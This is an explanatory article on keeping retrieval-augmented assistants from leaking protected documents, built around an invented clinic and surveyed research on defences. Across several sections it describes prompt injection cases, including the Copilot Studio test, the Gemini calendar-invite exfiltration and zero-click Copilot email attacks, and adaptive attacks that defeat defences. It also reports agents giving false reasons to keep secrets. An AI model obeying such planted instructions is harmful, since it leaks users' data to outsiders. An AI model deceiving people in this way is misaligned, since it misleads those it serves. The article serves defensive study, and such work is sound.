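# Selective disclosure before generation in retrieval pipelines exposed to prompt injection

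## How assistants that retrieve documents come to leak them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program fetches passages from a document store and gives them to a language model along with the user's question. Researchers at Facebook, now Meta, introduced it in 2020. A language model on its own relies on its training data, so its answers go out of date, and it produces plausible falsehoods on subjects that data barely covers. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that RAG eases both problems. RAG also lets an organisation build an assistant that answers from its own contracts, emails or patient records.

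Such an assistant usually serves people with different rights to those files. Selective disclosure means releasing the permitted parts of a source and withholding the rest, according to a stated rule. Several recent designs apply the rule before generation, when the answering model (the language model that writes the reply to the user) has not yet received any of the text. These designs are largely a response to prompt injection, the practice of writing text that makes a language model depart from its developers' instructions. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first among the risks of applications built on language models. Exposure to prompt injection grows with use. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use* reports a 2025 survey of 51 chief information officers of US states and territories,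 in which 82% said that employees used generative AI in their daily work, up from 53% a year earlier.

A small invented clinic will make the mechanism easier to follow. Its assistant searches three documents:

- an appointment note: "Anna Reyes saw Dr Holm on 4 March. Methotrexate, 15 mg once a week."
- a billing note: "Anna Reyes, visit of 4 March: £140, unpaid."
- a leaflet about a blood-pressure monitor, which the supplier wrote and emailed to the clinic.

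A billing clerk may see amounts but not doses or diagnoses. The clerk asks the assistant what Anna Reyes owes for her visit in March. The right answer is £140, and the clerk needs nothing else in the store.

### From the question to the answer

Before the clerk types anything, an indexing program splits each document into chunks, short passages that the system can retrieve one at a time. Mu and colleagues note that the central point gets lost in a large chunk, while very small chunks break up the meaning of the text. Chunk size also affects secrecy. If the clinic kept one running file per patient, a single chunk could easily hold both the £140 and the 15 mg.

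An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. When the clerk's question arrives, the same model converts it too, and the retriever compares the question's vector q with each chunk's vector d. A common measure is cosine similarity:

cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. Dividing by their lengths makes the score depend only on direction, so vectors that point the same way score 1 and vectors at right angles score 0. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Suppose the question is (2, 1), the billing note (3, 1), the appointment note (1, 1) and the leaflet (1, 3). The billing note scores 0.99, the appointment note 0.95 and the leaflet 0.71.

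The retriever keeps the k highest-scoring chunks, where k is set by the developers, and in many systems a second model (a re-ranker) refines the order of the candidates. With k set to 2, the clinic's retriever returns the billing note and the appointment note. The appointment note scores well because it concerns the same patient and the same visit. The scoring formula doesn't take into account who is asking, so the search often returns relevant text that the requester has no right to see.

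Another program now combines the developers' instructions, the clerk's question and the two notes into one text, called the context, from which the answering model generates its reply. Unless someone has removed the dose, it is in the context a line or two away from the amount, and only the model's own behaviour keeps it off the clerk's screen.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which covers 135 works published up to April 2026, defines two terms that apply here. Protected knowledge is content that the system may use to support an answer but must not reveal beyond what a disclosure policy permits. Disclosure is the "release or reconstruction" of protected knowledge beyond those limits. An assistant might legitimately use the appointment note to confirm that the visit took place, and deleting the note would prevent that use. Reconstruction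 counts as disclosure because a clerk who pieces the dose together from hints still learns it.

### Why text in a document can act as an instruction

The developers of the clinic's assistant would naturally start by instructing it not to tell billing staff about doses or diagnoses. But the context also holds other people's text, which exposes the assistant to prompt injection. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C compares this weakness with an older one, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database executes it. Programmers have a thorough remedy for SQL injection, the parameterised query, which passes commands and values to the database separately so that it never executes a value.

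Language models have no equivalent separation between instructions and data. A model receives one run of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes which token is likely to come next. The developers' rule, the clerk's question and the supplier's leaflet are all tokens in that run. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden a line telling the model to approve it. The recruiter meant the whole CV as data, but the model may treat the hidden line as an instruction.

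Developers can make this less likely by training models to prioritize genuine instructions, marking outside text as data, and running detectors over it. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, and he thinks prompt injection may never be fully fixed. According to Help Net Security, a report by the Center for Internet Security, a US non-profit, similarly concludes that training helps but is not enough on its own. This argument is based on how the models work, however, and doesn't show how often a well-trained model goes wrong, which matters a good deal to anyone deciding whether to trust a model to follow a rule.

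David C prefers to think of the problem as a "confused deputy", a component with wide privileges that a person with narrower ones can get to use them on that person's behalf. The clinic's assistant fits this description because it can open the appointment note and the clerk cannot.

### Two ways in

In injection through the question, also called direct prompt injection, the user types instructions meant to override the system's rules. *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk*, published by the security company Tenable on 11 December 2025, describes one case. Tenable's researchers made a travel-booking assistant with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents without writing code. They stored dummy customer records in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, according to Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents*. According to SecurityBrief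 UK, they also explicitly told the assistant to verify a customer's identity before sharing any information or changing a booking. The researchers then obtained several customers' records, including credit card details, using only typed messages. Tenable built both the assistant and the attack, so the test shows that such a rule can fail but not how often it fails in practice.

El Yadini (2026), in *I'll Have a Raw JSON, Please*, describes a case from November 2026 involving a customer-support assistant that a client of the security firm Quarkslab was preparing for release. More than two hundred attempts failed to extract its developers' instructions, but the assistant revealed internal procedures written for support staff.

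Security researchers call this sort of result prompt leaking, which means making a model reveal text from its context that was meant to stay private. The term first described attacks that exposed the developers' instructions. In a famous early case, retold in IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?*, a Stanford student named Kevin Liu got Microsoft's Bing Chat to display its instructions. Such a leak may do little damage. When the firm Pen Test Partners extracted internal system information from Eurostar's public chatbot, the chatbot had no connection to sensitive customer data, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. In a RAG system, the context also holds the documents the retriever has just fetched, and El Yadini's result suggests that an assistant that guards its instructions well may still protect those documents poorly.

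In indirect prompt injection, or injection through a document, an attacker plants instructions in text that the assistant will later retrieve. The attacker needs no access to the assistant, because an ordinary user triggers the instructions by asking an ordinary question. In January 2026, researchers at Miggo Security disclosed an example involving Google's assistant, Gemini, and Google Calendar. According to The Hacker News, the attacker sent the victim a calendar invitation with instructions in its description. When the victim later asked Gemini about the day's meetings, Gemini wrote a summary of the victim's private meetings into a new calendar event and gave the victim a harmless reply. In many company set-ups, the attacker could see the new event. SecurityWeek reports Miggo's explanation that the instructions got past Gemini's defences because they looked like something any user might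 ask for and were harmful only in context. Google confirmed the flaw and fixed it.

Newer products have had the same problem. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, described three ways an outsider's email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send out confidential data, even if the recipient never opened the email. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft's protections against this type of attack did not stop them. Microsoft patched all three flaws between September and November, and the researchers knew of no affected customers.

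In the clinic, an outsider could attack through the supplier's leaflet, because no one at the clinic wrote it and anyone at the supplier's office could have put anything into it.

### Disclosure and hijacking are different harms

Reports of these incidents tend to conflate two harms. Disclosure occurs when protected text reaches someone whom the rule excludes. Hijacking occurs when someone gains control over the model's behaviour that its developers did not intend them to have. Tenable's test produced both. The researchers obtained the customer records, then got the assistant to cut the price of a trip to $0, which disclosed nothing. Five months before the Miggo disclosure, Ben Nassi, Stav Cohen and Or Yair also used calendar invitations against Gemini assistants, in *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025). Their work is mainly of interest as an example of hijacking. They demonstrated 15 ways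 of exploiting a hijacked assistant's permissions, and Constantinescu (2025), in *Gemini AI Compromised Through Malicious Calendar Invites, Researchers Warn*, stressed that the effects reached into the physical world.

Xu and colleagues record an attack's point of entry separately from its aim, which may be to breach confidentiality (by extracting protected knowledge) or integrity (by making the system produce or act on content the attacker chose). Of the 64 works in their survey that mainly present attacks, 42 describe attacks that plant material in the document store before retrieval, mostly to corrupt the answers, and 16 describe attacks that aim to extract private knowledge.

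The clinic example shows why the distinction matters in practice. If the clerk asks for Anna Reyes's dose and the assistant supplies it, that is disclosure without hijacking. A line in the leaflet that makes the assistant recommend the supplier's monitor to every patient hijacks the assistant but discloses nothing. If a line makes the assistant add the patient's dose to every billing answer, the hijacking causes the disclosure, much as in the calendar case. Removing doses from the context would keep the clerk from learning them, whether the clerk asked for them or a planted line made the assistant add them, but it would not stop the advertisement. A sanitiser, which finds and removes planted instructions from retrieved text, might catch the advertisement but would not keep the dose from a clerk who asks for it.

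An assistant can leak documents even when nobody has manipulated it. Microsoft says Copilot only reaches data the user already has permission to view, but those permissions are often wrong. People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees*, relaying a report in Fortune, lists outdated sharing settings, public links and overly large groups among the causes. Such mistakes did less harm when a person had to search for the file. Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security company Zenity, says his firm has seen "many cases" of agents revealing material information to employees who should not have had it.

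The calendar and email attacks show a different limit of checking the requester's rights. Even a strict check would have let the assistant retrieve the material, because the victim was entitled to read all of it. The harm occurred when the assistant then passed it to an outsider.

### Where the rule should sit

Designers of these systems disagree about which component should enforce a rule like the clinic's. One option is to give the answering model both notes and the rule, as Tenable's test assistant did, and rely on the model's training to keep the dose out of the reply. Because the model sees the question and the full text, it can release only what is needed to answer, but it also reads the leaflet.

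The clinic could instead put a redactor between the retriever and the answering model to mask or rewrite the sensitive parts of each note. A design called SD-RAG uses a second language model as the redactor. The answering model then cannot reveal the dose, because it never receives it. But the redactor has to process the retrieved text, and if it is a language model, David C's argument about instructions and data applies to it too.

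A gate avoids that exposure by applying a fixed rule, which permits or denies a document based on its labels and the requester's identity. The wording of a leaflet cannot change the result. David C leans towards recommending deterministic safeguards of this kind, outside the model. However, a gate is only as reliable as its labels, and it cannot release part of a document.

Some practitioners doubt that leaks are best stopped before generation. El Yadini concludes that filtering the output is the only remedy that works. Bargury compares keeping sensitive data out of an agent's reach to Whac-a-Mole and would put more effort into detecting leaks and reacting fast. For the clinic, the question is whether the answering model should ever receive "15 mg once a week" when the billing clerk is asking and, if not, whether a language model or a fixed rule should remove it.

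## The case for leaving the disclosure rule with the answering model

Suppose the appointment note also recorded that Anna Reyes would be in hospital until May, and the clerk asked when to send her a reminder about the £140. A model that read the whole note could answer "not before May" without giving a reason. It would have no basis for that answer if a redactor had already removed everything about her health, or if a gate kept the note from billing staff.

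Srivastav, Pape and colleagues (2026) make this argument in general terms in *Contextual Candour*. They think an organisation with millions of emails, reports and wiki pages cannot practically tag each one with fine-grained permissions, because documents mix restricted and unrestricted material and a fact may be appropriate for one role but not another. Organisations instead write rules about types of information, such as doses, wherever they are stored. A language model also draws conclusions from several documents at once, and a conclusion that appears in none of them has no label for a gate to check. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that control over disclosure has to be part of generation.

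The design also costs little because it needs only one model call and nobody has to label the archive. A manager can change the rule by editing a sentence. If better models are more reliable at withholding confidential information, each model upgrade will strengthen the clinic's control over disclosure.

### Rules written in the prompt

The simplest version, which researchers call redacted contextual question answering, puts the rule in the developers' instructions. The model answers from the documents in its context while following disclosure rules written in plain language, such as "hide the names of patients". Al Masoud, Arazzi and Nocera (2026) use this approach as the baseline for their redactor in *SD-RAG*. They point out that the researchers who introduced it assumed a trusted user who would not try to inject instructions. Most billing clerks fit that assumption, but one who is determined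 enough to try injection to get the dose does not.

How well a model follows a disclosure rule depends heavily on the rule's wording. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company's Slack workspace in which AI agents divided up work for four employees. Two of the agents could read private messages showing that their employee refused to work with a colleague who had harassed her, and another agent kept asking for reasons. Across seven open-weight models, 71% of the agents with access to the messages disclosed the preference when their instructions did not mention confidentiality. The figure fell to 29% with a general instruction not to reveal or hint at private matters, and to 1% with a strong, specific one.

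That 1% is encouraging, but keeping information confidential caused other problems. Under the general instruction, 107 of the 135 agents that tried to keep their employee away from the colleague gave false or misleading reasons, and most runs ended without a valid division of the work. The clinic's assistant has an easier task because it can tell the clerk that it may not give out doses. However, the agents in this experiment faced persistent questions but no attempt to override their instructions.

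A model can also reveal a secret without stating it. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), models wrote stories under instructions that contained a secret word and told them not to mention it or hint at it. A guesser choosing between two options picked the right one about 78% of the time for stories by Claude Opus 4.6 and 42% for GPT-5.4, where chance was 50%. When the instructions told the models to avoid every association with the word, they overcorrected. Accuracy fell to 25% for Opus and 9% for GPT-5.4, so reversing the guesses would usually have given the right answer. However, a story offers more opportunities to reveal a secret than a one-line answer about a bill.

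### Training a model to rank instructions by source

Instruction-hierarchy training teaches the model whose instructions take priority. Eric Wallace and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 with three levels. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) describes the order OpenAI now uses, from highest priority to lowest: system messages from the model's provider, messages from the application developer, messages from the user, and tool messages, which contain whatever a program has fetched from outside.

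The model should work down this list. Let B(i−1) be the set of replies that the higher-ranked sources still allow, and C(i) the set of replies that satisfy the next source's instructions. Then:

B(i) = B(i−1) ∩ C(i) if the two sets share at least one reply; otherwise B(i) = B(i−1)

In the clinic, the developers' rule excludes every reply that contains a dose, and the clerk's request for a short answer narrows the set further. The model should ignore a line in the leaflet that demands the dose, because none of the remaining replies contains one. The leaflet's advertisement is harder to handle. Some of the remaining replies recommend the supplier's monitor, so under this formula the model should include the recommendation unless the developers have told it to take no instructions from documents.

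Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train GPT-5-Mini on tasks that each set a simple high-priority rule, such as never revealing a PIN. A second model attacked with low-priority messages, revising them based on the results, while a short program checked whether each reply kept the rule. Some tasks made harmless requests look forbidden, so that a model could not score well by refusing everything. Average robustness across 16 tests rose from 84.1% to 94.1%, and the score on OpenAI's internal set of fixed prompt injections rose from 44% to 100%. The trained model got slightly worse at ordinary conversation, with its win rate against OpenAI's older o1 falling from 71% to 66%.

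This kind of training ranks sources of instructions, but the clinic also has to distinguish between people. A billing clerk and a doctor both write user messages, so the developers must still state what each may see. The model must also still recognise a dose. Adding a level for each role may not work. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) notes that models learn fewer than five fixed levels, and that it is unclear whether they can generalise to many more. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a five-level version in which training treats violations of the highest levels as the most severe.

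### Training on roles and permissions

Srivastav and colleagues train the answering model to adjust the detail of its answer to the requester's role. A program supplies the role, and the model reads everything before it answers. Their clinical records have six layers, from the patient's identification to the treatment plan, and each requester has one of three roles: administrative, clinical support or medical staff. Reinforcement learning rewards answers that stay within the layers allowed for that role and contain a suitable amount of detail.

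A separate penalty applies when a judge model finds that an answer has disclosed a forbidden fact. Leaving out a surcharge for personal identifiers, the penalty for each such fact is:

P = −β [ρc + (1 − ρ)m]

Here c is the judge's confidence, m is the severity of the leak, ρ sets the balance between them and β sets the overall size. Exact disclosure is the most severe type, followed by paraphrase and then approximation. Both "15 mg once a week" and "somewhere between 10 and 20 mg" would therefore incur a penalty, but the first would incur a larger one.

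The trained models disclosed the appropriate amount in 53–90% of cases, against 7–51% for the prompted, gated and conventionally fine-tuned alternatives. That is a large improvement, but the trained models still disclosed the wrong amount in between a tenth and nearly half of cases. The method also needs a person or another model to sort the training records into layers, so labelling is unnecessary only after training. Srivastav and colleagues rely on other defences to stop a user from changing the role through prompt injection.

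### A direct comparison

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and a separate permission check on the same questions. They used databases, where a program can determine exactly whether a request is allowed. They took the databases from Spider and BIRD, two public collections of questions with matching database queries, and gave each database four roles. The first has access to everything, the second to only some tables, the third to every table but only some columns, and the fourth to very little. This produced about 19,600 test queries over 153 databases from Spider and 35,800 over 80 databases from BIRD. A fixed program labelled each query "permit" if the role had access to every table and column the query required, and "deny" if not.

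In the prompted design, one model read the question and the access policy, then either wrote a database query or refused. In the two-step design, one model wrote the query without seeing the policy and another checked the query against it. For the third design, Klisura and colleagues fine-tuned two small models on examples from Spider, half of them permitted and half denied. They scored refusals by F1, which combines precision P (the share of refusals that were correct) with recall R (the share of forbidden requests that the system refused):

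F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table gives these scores for prompts without worked examples.

| Data and model | One prompt | Separate check by the same model | Separate check by GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spider, GPT-4o-mini | 0.797 | 0.877 | 0.877 | – |
| Spider, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.832 | 0.849 | 0.883 | – |
| Spider, Llama 3.1 | 0.713 | 0.656 | 0.871 | 0.878 |
| Spider, Mistral-7B | 0.599 | 0.661 | 0.874 | 0.933 |
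| BIRD, GPT-4o-mini | 0.701 | 0.852 | 0.852 | – |
| BIRD, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.757 | 0.850 | 0.851 | – |
| BIRD, Llama 3.1 | 0.633 | 0.671 | 0.839 | 0.646 |
| BIRD, Mistral-7B | 0.552 | 0.654 | 0.816 | 0.663 |

When the same model did both jobs, separating them raised the score in seven of the eight comparisons. But for the weaker models, most of the improvement came from using a better checker. Mistral's score on Spider rose from 0.599 to 0.661 when it checked its own queries, and to 0.874 when GPT-4o-mini checked them. Llama and Mistral had a precision of only about 0.5 as checkers, so roughly half their refusals withheld something the requester was entitled to receive.

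Klisura and colleagues describe the two-step design as consistently better, but when the prompt included worked examples, GPT-4o-mini scored higher on Spider with one prompt (0.832) than with the separate check (0.775). In the same condition, however, permitted answers were better with the separate check, as the share of queries that ran and returned the right result rose from 60.9% to 73.3%.

Fine-tuning gave the best score on Spider, but the models had been trained on Spider and did much worse on BIRD. As BIRD's policies grew from about 2,700 characters to 22,700, F1 fell for every design, from 0.81 to 0.63 for a single prompt, from 0.90 to 0.69 for the separate check, and from 0.77 to 0.55 for the fine-tuned model. Klisura and colleagues also report that the separate check leaked 33% of the time under the longest policies. This seems inconsistent with the recall of 0.974 they give for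 the same condition, which would mean it let through fewer than 3% of forbidden requests.

Most of the models in this comparison predate 2025, so it is better evidence about the designs than about current error rates. A fixed program could also judge its requests perfectly, since one produced the labels. Requests in plain language were harder to judge. On OrgAccess, a benchmark of requests within an organisation, a separate check raised GPT-4o-mini's average F1 from 0.29 to 0.38 on the easy cases and from 0.20 to 0.25 on the hard ones.

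### Whether stronger models keep secrets better

*CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 125 simulated office tasks. In each, an agent had to write to someone using retrieved emails, chats and meeting transcripts, which normally contained four items the recipient needed and four the recipient should not see. The models disclosed at least one sensitive item in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. GPT-5 did so more often than the older GPT-4o (27.8% against 21.3%), but it also passed on more of the necessary information (93% against 87%). Among three sizes of GPT-4.1, the larger models leaked more. Fu and colleagues think this is partly because small models overlook details in long documents, which is not a reliable way to protect sensitive information.

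More reasoning by GPT-5 reduced leaks only slightly. An instruction to withhold sensitive information cut the share of cases with a leak to 21.3%, but the share of necessary information that the agent shared fell to 81%. When users listed relevant sources for the agent without first checking them for sensitive material, the share of cases with a leak nearly doubled.

These results make it seem less likely that general progress will solve the problem. However, the models had to work out for themselves what was sensitive, whereas the clinic would tell its assistant. Fu and colleagues accept that larger models are better at following explicit rules. Taraz and colleagues, using newer models, obtained a 1% disclosure rate with a specific instruction, which also suggests that models follow a stated rule much more easily than an unstated norm.

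Other 2026 evidence suggests that training is the important factor. *PrivacyPeek* (2026) attributes restraint to instruction-following and deliberate privacy training rather than size. Among agents that acquired a significant amount of sensitive information, GPT-5.1 withheld most often, but it withheld everything in only 18.5% of the cases in which it had acquired any. Marking the information itself as confidential improved only three agents by 3% or more. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) gives examples in which GPT-5.5, Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro disclosed too much and a far smaller model trained for privacy did not. Gemini was told to give only a general reason for someone's absence, but it mentioned a safehouse and police protection. Selected examples cannot establish a failure rate, but they suggest that the clinic should not expect the next general upgrade to make the model more discreet.

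### Attackers who adapt

Defences against prompt injection often do well against a fixed list of attacks. An adaptive attacker, who knows or observes the defence and changes the attack in response, is a much harder test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences with automated methods and a competition that drew more than 500 people. Two of the defences rely on the prompt. Spotlighting sets trusted text apart with special markers, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive attacks more than 95% of the time. Adaptive attacks also defeated trained defences, raising the success rate against Meta SecAlign from 2% to 96% and succeeding against StruQ in every case tested.

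The attackers had large computing budgets, and most of the prompt-injection tests involved hijacking the model rather than extracting a protected document. But a rule in the prompt protects the dose only while the model follows the prompt. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) likewise describes the priority of system instructions in proprietary models as brittle.

Nasr and colleagues argue that in earlier work on image recognition, training of this kind produced real robustness only when researchers optimised the attacks during training. Guo and colleagues, including Nasr, generated attacks during training and got better results. They paid 127 people to attack the models and offered a bonus for success. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original GPT-5-Mini, 11.7% against the trained version and 7.1% when the trained model also checked its own output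 in a second call. They made an average of 52 attempts per task against the trained version, as many as a determined employee could make in an afternoon. An automated attacker trained against the model also succeeded more often as its training continued.

### What would vindicate this position

None of these experiments combines a stated disclosure rule, retrieved documents, a requester with a known role and an attacker who adapts. A convincing test would compare a model given the full notes and the rule with the same model given redacted notes, while attackers who know both designs try to obtain the dose. The case for leaving the rule with the answering model would hold if the model with full notes leaked no more than the one with redacted notes and gave more useful answers. For ordinary use, about 3,000 independent questions without a leak would show with 95% confidence that the leak rate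 is below one in a thousand. This calculation doesn't work for adaptive attackers, because one who finds a successful attack can repeat it.

The claim that the control improves as models improve needs separate evidence that successive general releases leak less under the same explicit rule without withholding more of what the requester needs. The case for leaving the rule with the answering model is easier to make where users have little reason to attack and a leak would do little harm, as with an assistant that answers staff questions about draft meeting agendas.

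## The case for withholding data before the model answers

An attacker who takes full control of the answering model can make it repeat its entire context. If a clinic has already removed a drug dose from the notes in that context, the attacker gets the notes without the dose. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a fixed rule chooses the documents, and points out that the model "cannot disclose a record it was never given".

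If a piece of data, such as a dose, is withheld from the model and the model has no other way to learn it, an attacker's thousandth attempt to extract it is no more likely to succeed than the first. Developers cannot say the same of a model that has the data and is trained to resist prompt injection. The training that Guo and colleagues used made attacks succeed less often, but each further attempt gave the attackers another chance.

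### The prompt sanitization principle

Al Masoud and colleagues turn the argument into a design rule, the prompt sanitization principle. If a system returns a model's output directly to an untrusted person, the prompt must not contain both unfiltered database content and unfiltered user input. The clinic can combine the full notes with a question it wrote itself, because the clerk then has no way to redirect the model, or it can combine the clerk's own words with harmless text, which leaves the clerk nothing to extract. Tenable's travel assistant had access to customers' records while it read whatever people typed, and its instructions were the only protection for those records.

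Designers have to apply the principle to each prompt in the chain. In SD-RAG, the redacting model reads the full notes but not the clerk's question. It passes the redacted notes to the answering model, which reads them with the question. The principle covers what users type, but not what suppliers write in leaflets. Al Masoud and colleagues assume that nobody has planted instructions in the documents.

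### A limit on what any prompt can extract

Information theory gives the argument a precise form. Let S be the secret (here, the dose), C the redacted context and A the answer. Entropy measures how uncertain someone is about S, in bits:

H(S) = −Σ p(s) log₂ p(s)

Here p(s) is the probability of each possible dose. The mutual information between S and C is the average amount by which reading C reduces that uncertainty:

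I(S;C) = H(S) − H(S|C)

H(S|C) is the average uncertainty about the dose that remains once C is known. The mutual information is zero if C provides no information about the dose and equals H(S) if C always determines the dose.

Now hold the question fixed. The model computes A from C, the question and some random choices that have nothing to do with the dose. For someone who already has C, the answer therefore adds nothing about S, which means that I(S;A|C) = 0. There are two ways to divide up what C and A together reveal about S:

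I(S;C,A) = I(S;C) + I(S;A|C) = I(S;A) + I(S;C|A)

The term I(S;A|C) is zero and mutual information is never negative, so:

I(S;A) ≤ I(S;C)

This result, known as the data-processing inequality, does not depend on how the model was trained or whether it follows instructions, so it also applies to a model that an attacker has hijacked.

Suppose the clinic prescribes methotrexate in eight equally likely doses, from 2.5 mg to 20 mg in steps of 2.5 mg. The dose carries log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The redactor masks the number, but the surrounding text always narrows the possibilities to two. In Anna Reyes's note, for example, a leftover remark about her tablets fits only 12.5 mg and 15 mg. One bit of uncertainty remains, so the redacted note exposes 2 bits. No prompt can extract more than that, but the clerk's chance of guessing the dose has risen from one in eight to one in two. A redactor that produced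 the same text for all eight doses would expose no information about the dose.

Mutual information is an average, so it can hide serious failures. If a redactor leaves the dose untouched in one note out of a hundred and hides it perfectly in the rest, the mutual information is only 0.03 bits, but anyone who reads the faulty note learns that patient's exact dose. The data processing inequality also shows only that the answering model cannot make the leak worse, not how good the redactor is.

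### When the limit fails

The derivation requires that the dose can affect the answer only through the redacted context. A model trained on the sensitive documents can break this condition through its weights. Al Masoud and colleagues explicitly assume that the redactor was not trained on them, and the same must be true of the answering model. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, note that large models memorise training data and can reproduce it almost word for word. They conclude that if an organisation fine-tunes a model on all its documents, only people allowed to read every document can safely use it.

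An assistant can also get the dose from tools, memory or logs. With its own search tool, it could fetch the original appointment note, and with access to the system's logs, it might find the text from before it was redacted. If a doctor and the clerk share an assistant with long-term memory, the dose could come from the doctor's earlier conversation. Thornton and colleagues say their design does not prevent a model from repeating earlier context, because the design controls only which documents the model receives.

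The user's wording may also affect what the system withholds. SD-RAG applies only the constraints that rank highest for a request, and two of the five ranking methods that Al Masoud and colleagues tested use the question. A clerk might be able to word a question so that the rule about doses falls below the cut-off. The inequality would still hold for that question, but C would contain the dose. Thornton and colleagues avoid this by basing the decision on the requester's role and the document's label, never on the text of the request. They also warn that if a system ranks sensitive documents before checking permissions, the order of the results can reveal information. If the clerk searches for patients on 15 mg and Anna Reyes's note comes first, the ranking suggests her dose even if the number in the note is masked.

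Repeated questions can retrieve different passages. One redacted passage might narrow the dose to two possible values, and another might rule out one of them, so the limit for a whole conversation depends on all the passages together.

Finally, the argument for withholding data applies to disclosure, not to hijacking of the model. When Al Masoud and colleagues attacked their own system, the answering model stopped doing its task and output its already redacted context. An attacker with that much control could also have made it state a false bill.

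### Hiding the question from the model that writes

SD-RAG satisfies the prompt sanitization principle by filtering the data. *Highlight & Summarize* (Cherubin and Paverd, 2025) filters the user's input instead. It is designed for a company chatbot that answers from documents the company has checked, while some users try to make the chatbot say something embarrassing or do unrelated work.

The first component, the highlighter, reads the question and the retrieved documents and selects relevant passages. A fixed program then checks that each passage is an exact, unbroken extract that meets a minimum word count and that no two passages overlap. The second component, the summariser, receives only these passages, without the question. It predicts what question they answer and writes a reply. If the clerk asks what Anna Reyes owes, the highlighter copies the billing note, and the summariser writes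 that she owes £140 for her visit on 4 March.

Cherubin and Paverd measure an attacker's power by the model's control region, the set of outputs that at least one prompt can produce with probability β or more. The probabilities of a prompt's outputs add up to 1, so each prompt can produce at most 1/β outputs with probability β or more. If P is the set of possible prompts, the control region therefore contains at most |P|/β outputs.

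For an ordinary assistant, P is enormous, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 200 tokens. A 1,000-token document contains at most 200,000 unbroken passages of up to 200 tokens. If the highlighter forwards one of them, an attacker can reliably obtain at most 400,000 different outputs at β = 0.5, though some of those could still be harmful.

Cherubin and Paverd tested the design by entering, as questions, 1,028 prompts that had succeeded in an earlier prompt-injection competition at making an assistant send an email. The ordinary RAG system attempted to send one in 81% of cases, the highlighter alone in 93%, and the full Highlight & Summarize system in none. The attacks therefore still hijacked the highlighter but did not reach the summarizer.

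These prompts were not written to defeat this design. An attacker who knew the design could try to make the highlighter select scattered words that form a new sentence. Cherubin and Paverd argue that the minimum passage length makes this extremely difficult, and they show that a five-word minimum rules out one such sentence. Their argument and single example are weaker evidence than a search by determined attackers would provide.

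Answers were not much worse. On RepliQA, a set of questions about invented people and events, the most accurate version was right 95% of the time, against 94% for ordinary RAG. On biomedical questions it scored 89% against 86%. Language models graded the answers. But this version declined only 1% of the questions that the documents could not answer, while ordinary RAG declined 24%. It also took 8.7 seconds per question instead of 0.8. The design works poorly when the answer requires a calculation. If the clerk asked for the total of three unpaid bills, the summariser would probably list the amounts, because nothing in its input would indicate that the clerk wanted a sum.

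The clerk can still get the dose by asking for it, because the highlighter can select the line that contains it and the summariser will report it. Cherubin and Paverd state that they do not try to prevent information extraction, and they assume that the attacker may already know every document. Their design still satisfies the prompt sanitization principle, since the summariser's prompt contains no user input and the highlighter's output does not go directly to the user. Satisfying the principle therefore does not ensure confidentiality. In terms of the inequality, the highlighted passage can carry all 3 bits, and the user's question determines which passage the summariser receives.

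### Choosing the data before the conversation starts

An earlier design from Google restricts what the model can disclose. In *AirGapAgent*, Bagdasarian, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) considered a personal assistant that knows a great deal about its user and deals with outsiders on the user's behalf. For example, a restaurant taking a booking needs the user's name and phone number but not their medical history. An outsider can try context hijacking, the researchers' term for inventing circumstances in which a disclosure would seem appropriate.

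One solution uses two models. The first, a minimiser, reads the user's data and the task the user has set, and selects the items the task requires. It receives nothing from outsiders, so their questions cannot change the selection. The second model then talks to the outsider with only those items in its context. If the outsider genuinely needs something else, the assistant can ask the user to approve it.

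Bagdasarian and colleagues generated 20 user profiles and tested the assistant on tasks such as booking a table or a doctor's appointment. In the main test, an ordinary assistant based on Gemini Ultra withheld 94.4% of the private items when the outsider simply asked for them, but only 45.2% under attack. The two-model version withheld 97.2% when simply asked and 96.7% under attack. However, it shared less of the data the task required (87.3% under attack, against 98.2% for the ordinary assistant), because the minimiser sometimes removed too much. With GPT-4, the two-model design raised the share withheld under attack from 31.4% to 86.8%. These figures are mainly of historical interest, because the models are now old and the outsider had only one turn.

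A larger test with 26 types of personal information illustrates the inequality. The minimiser kept 90% of the private items out of the second model's context, and the assistant as a whole withheld 93% under attack. The attacks obtained most of the items the minimiser had let through by mistake and, by the test's definition, none that it had removed. An attacker could still guess some removed items, since an email address often suggests a name or gender.

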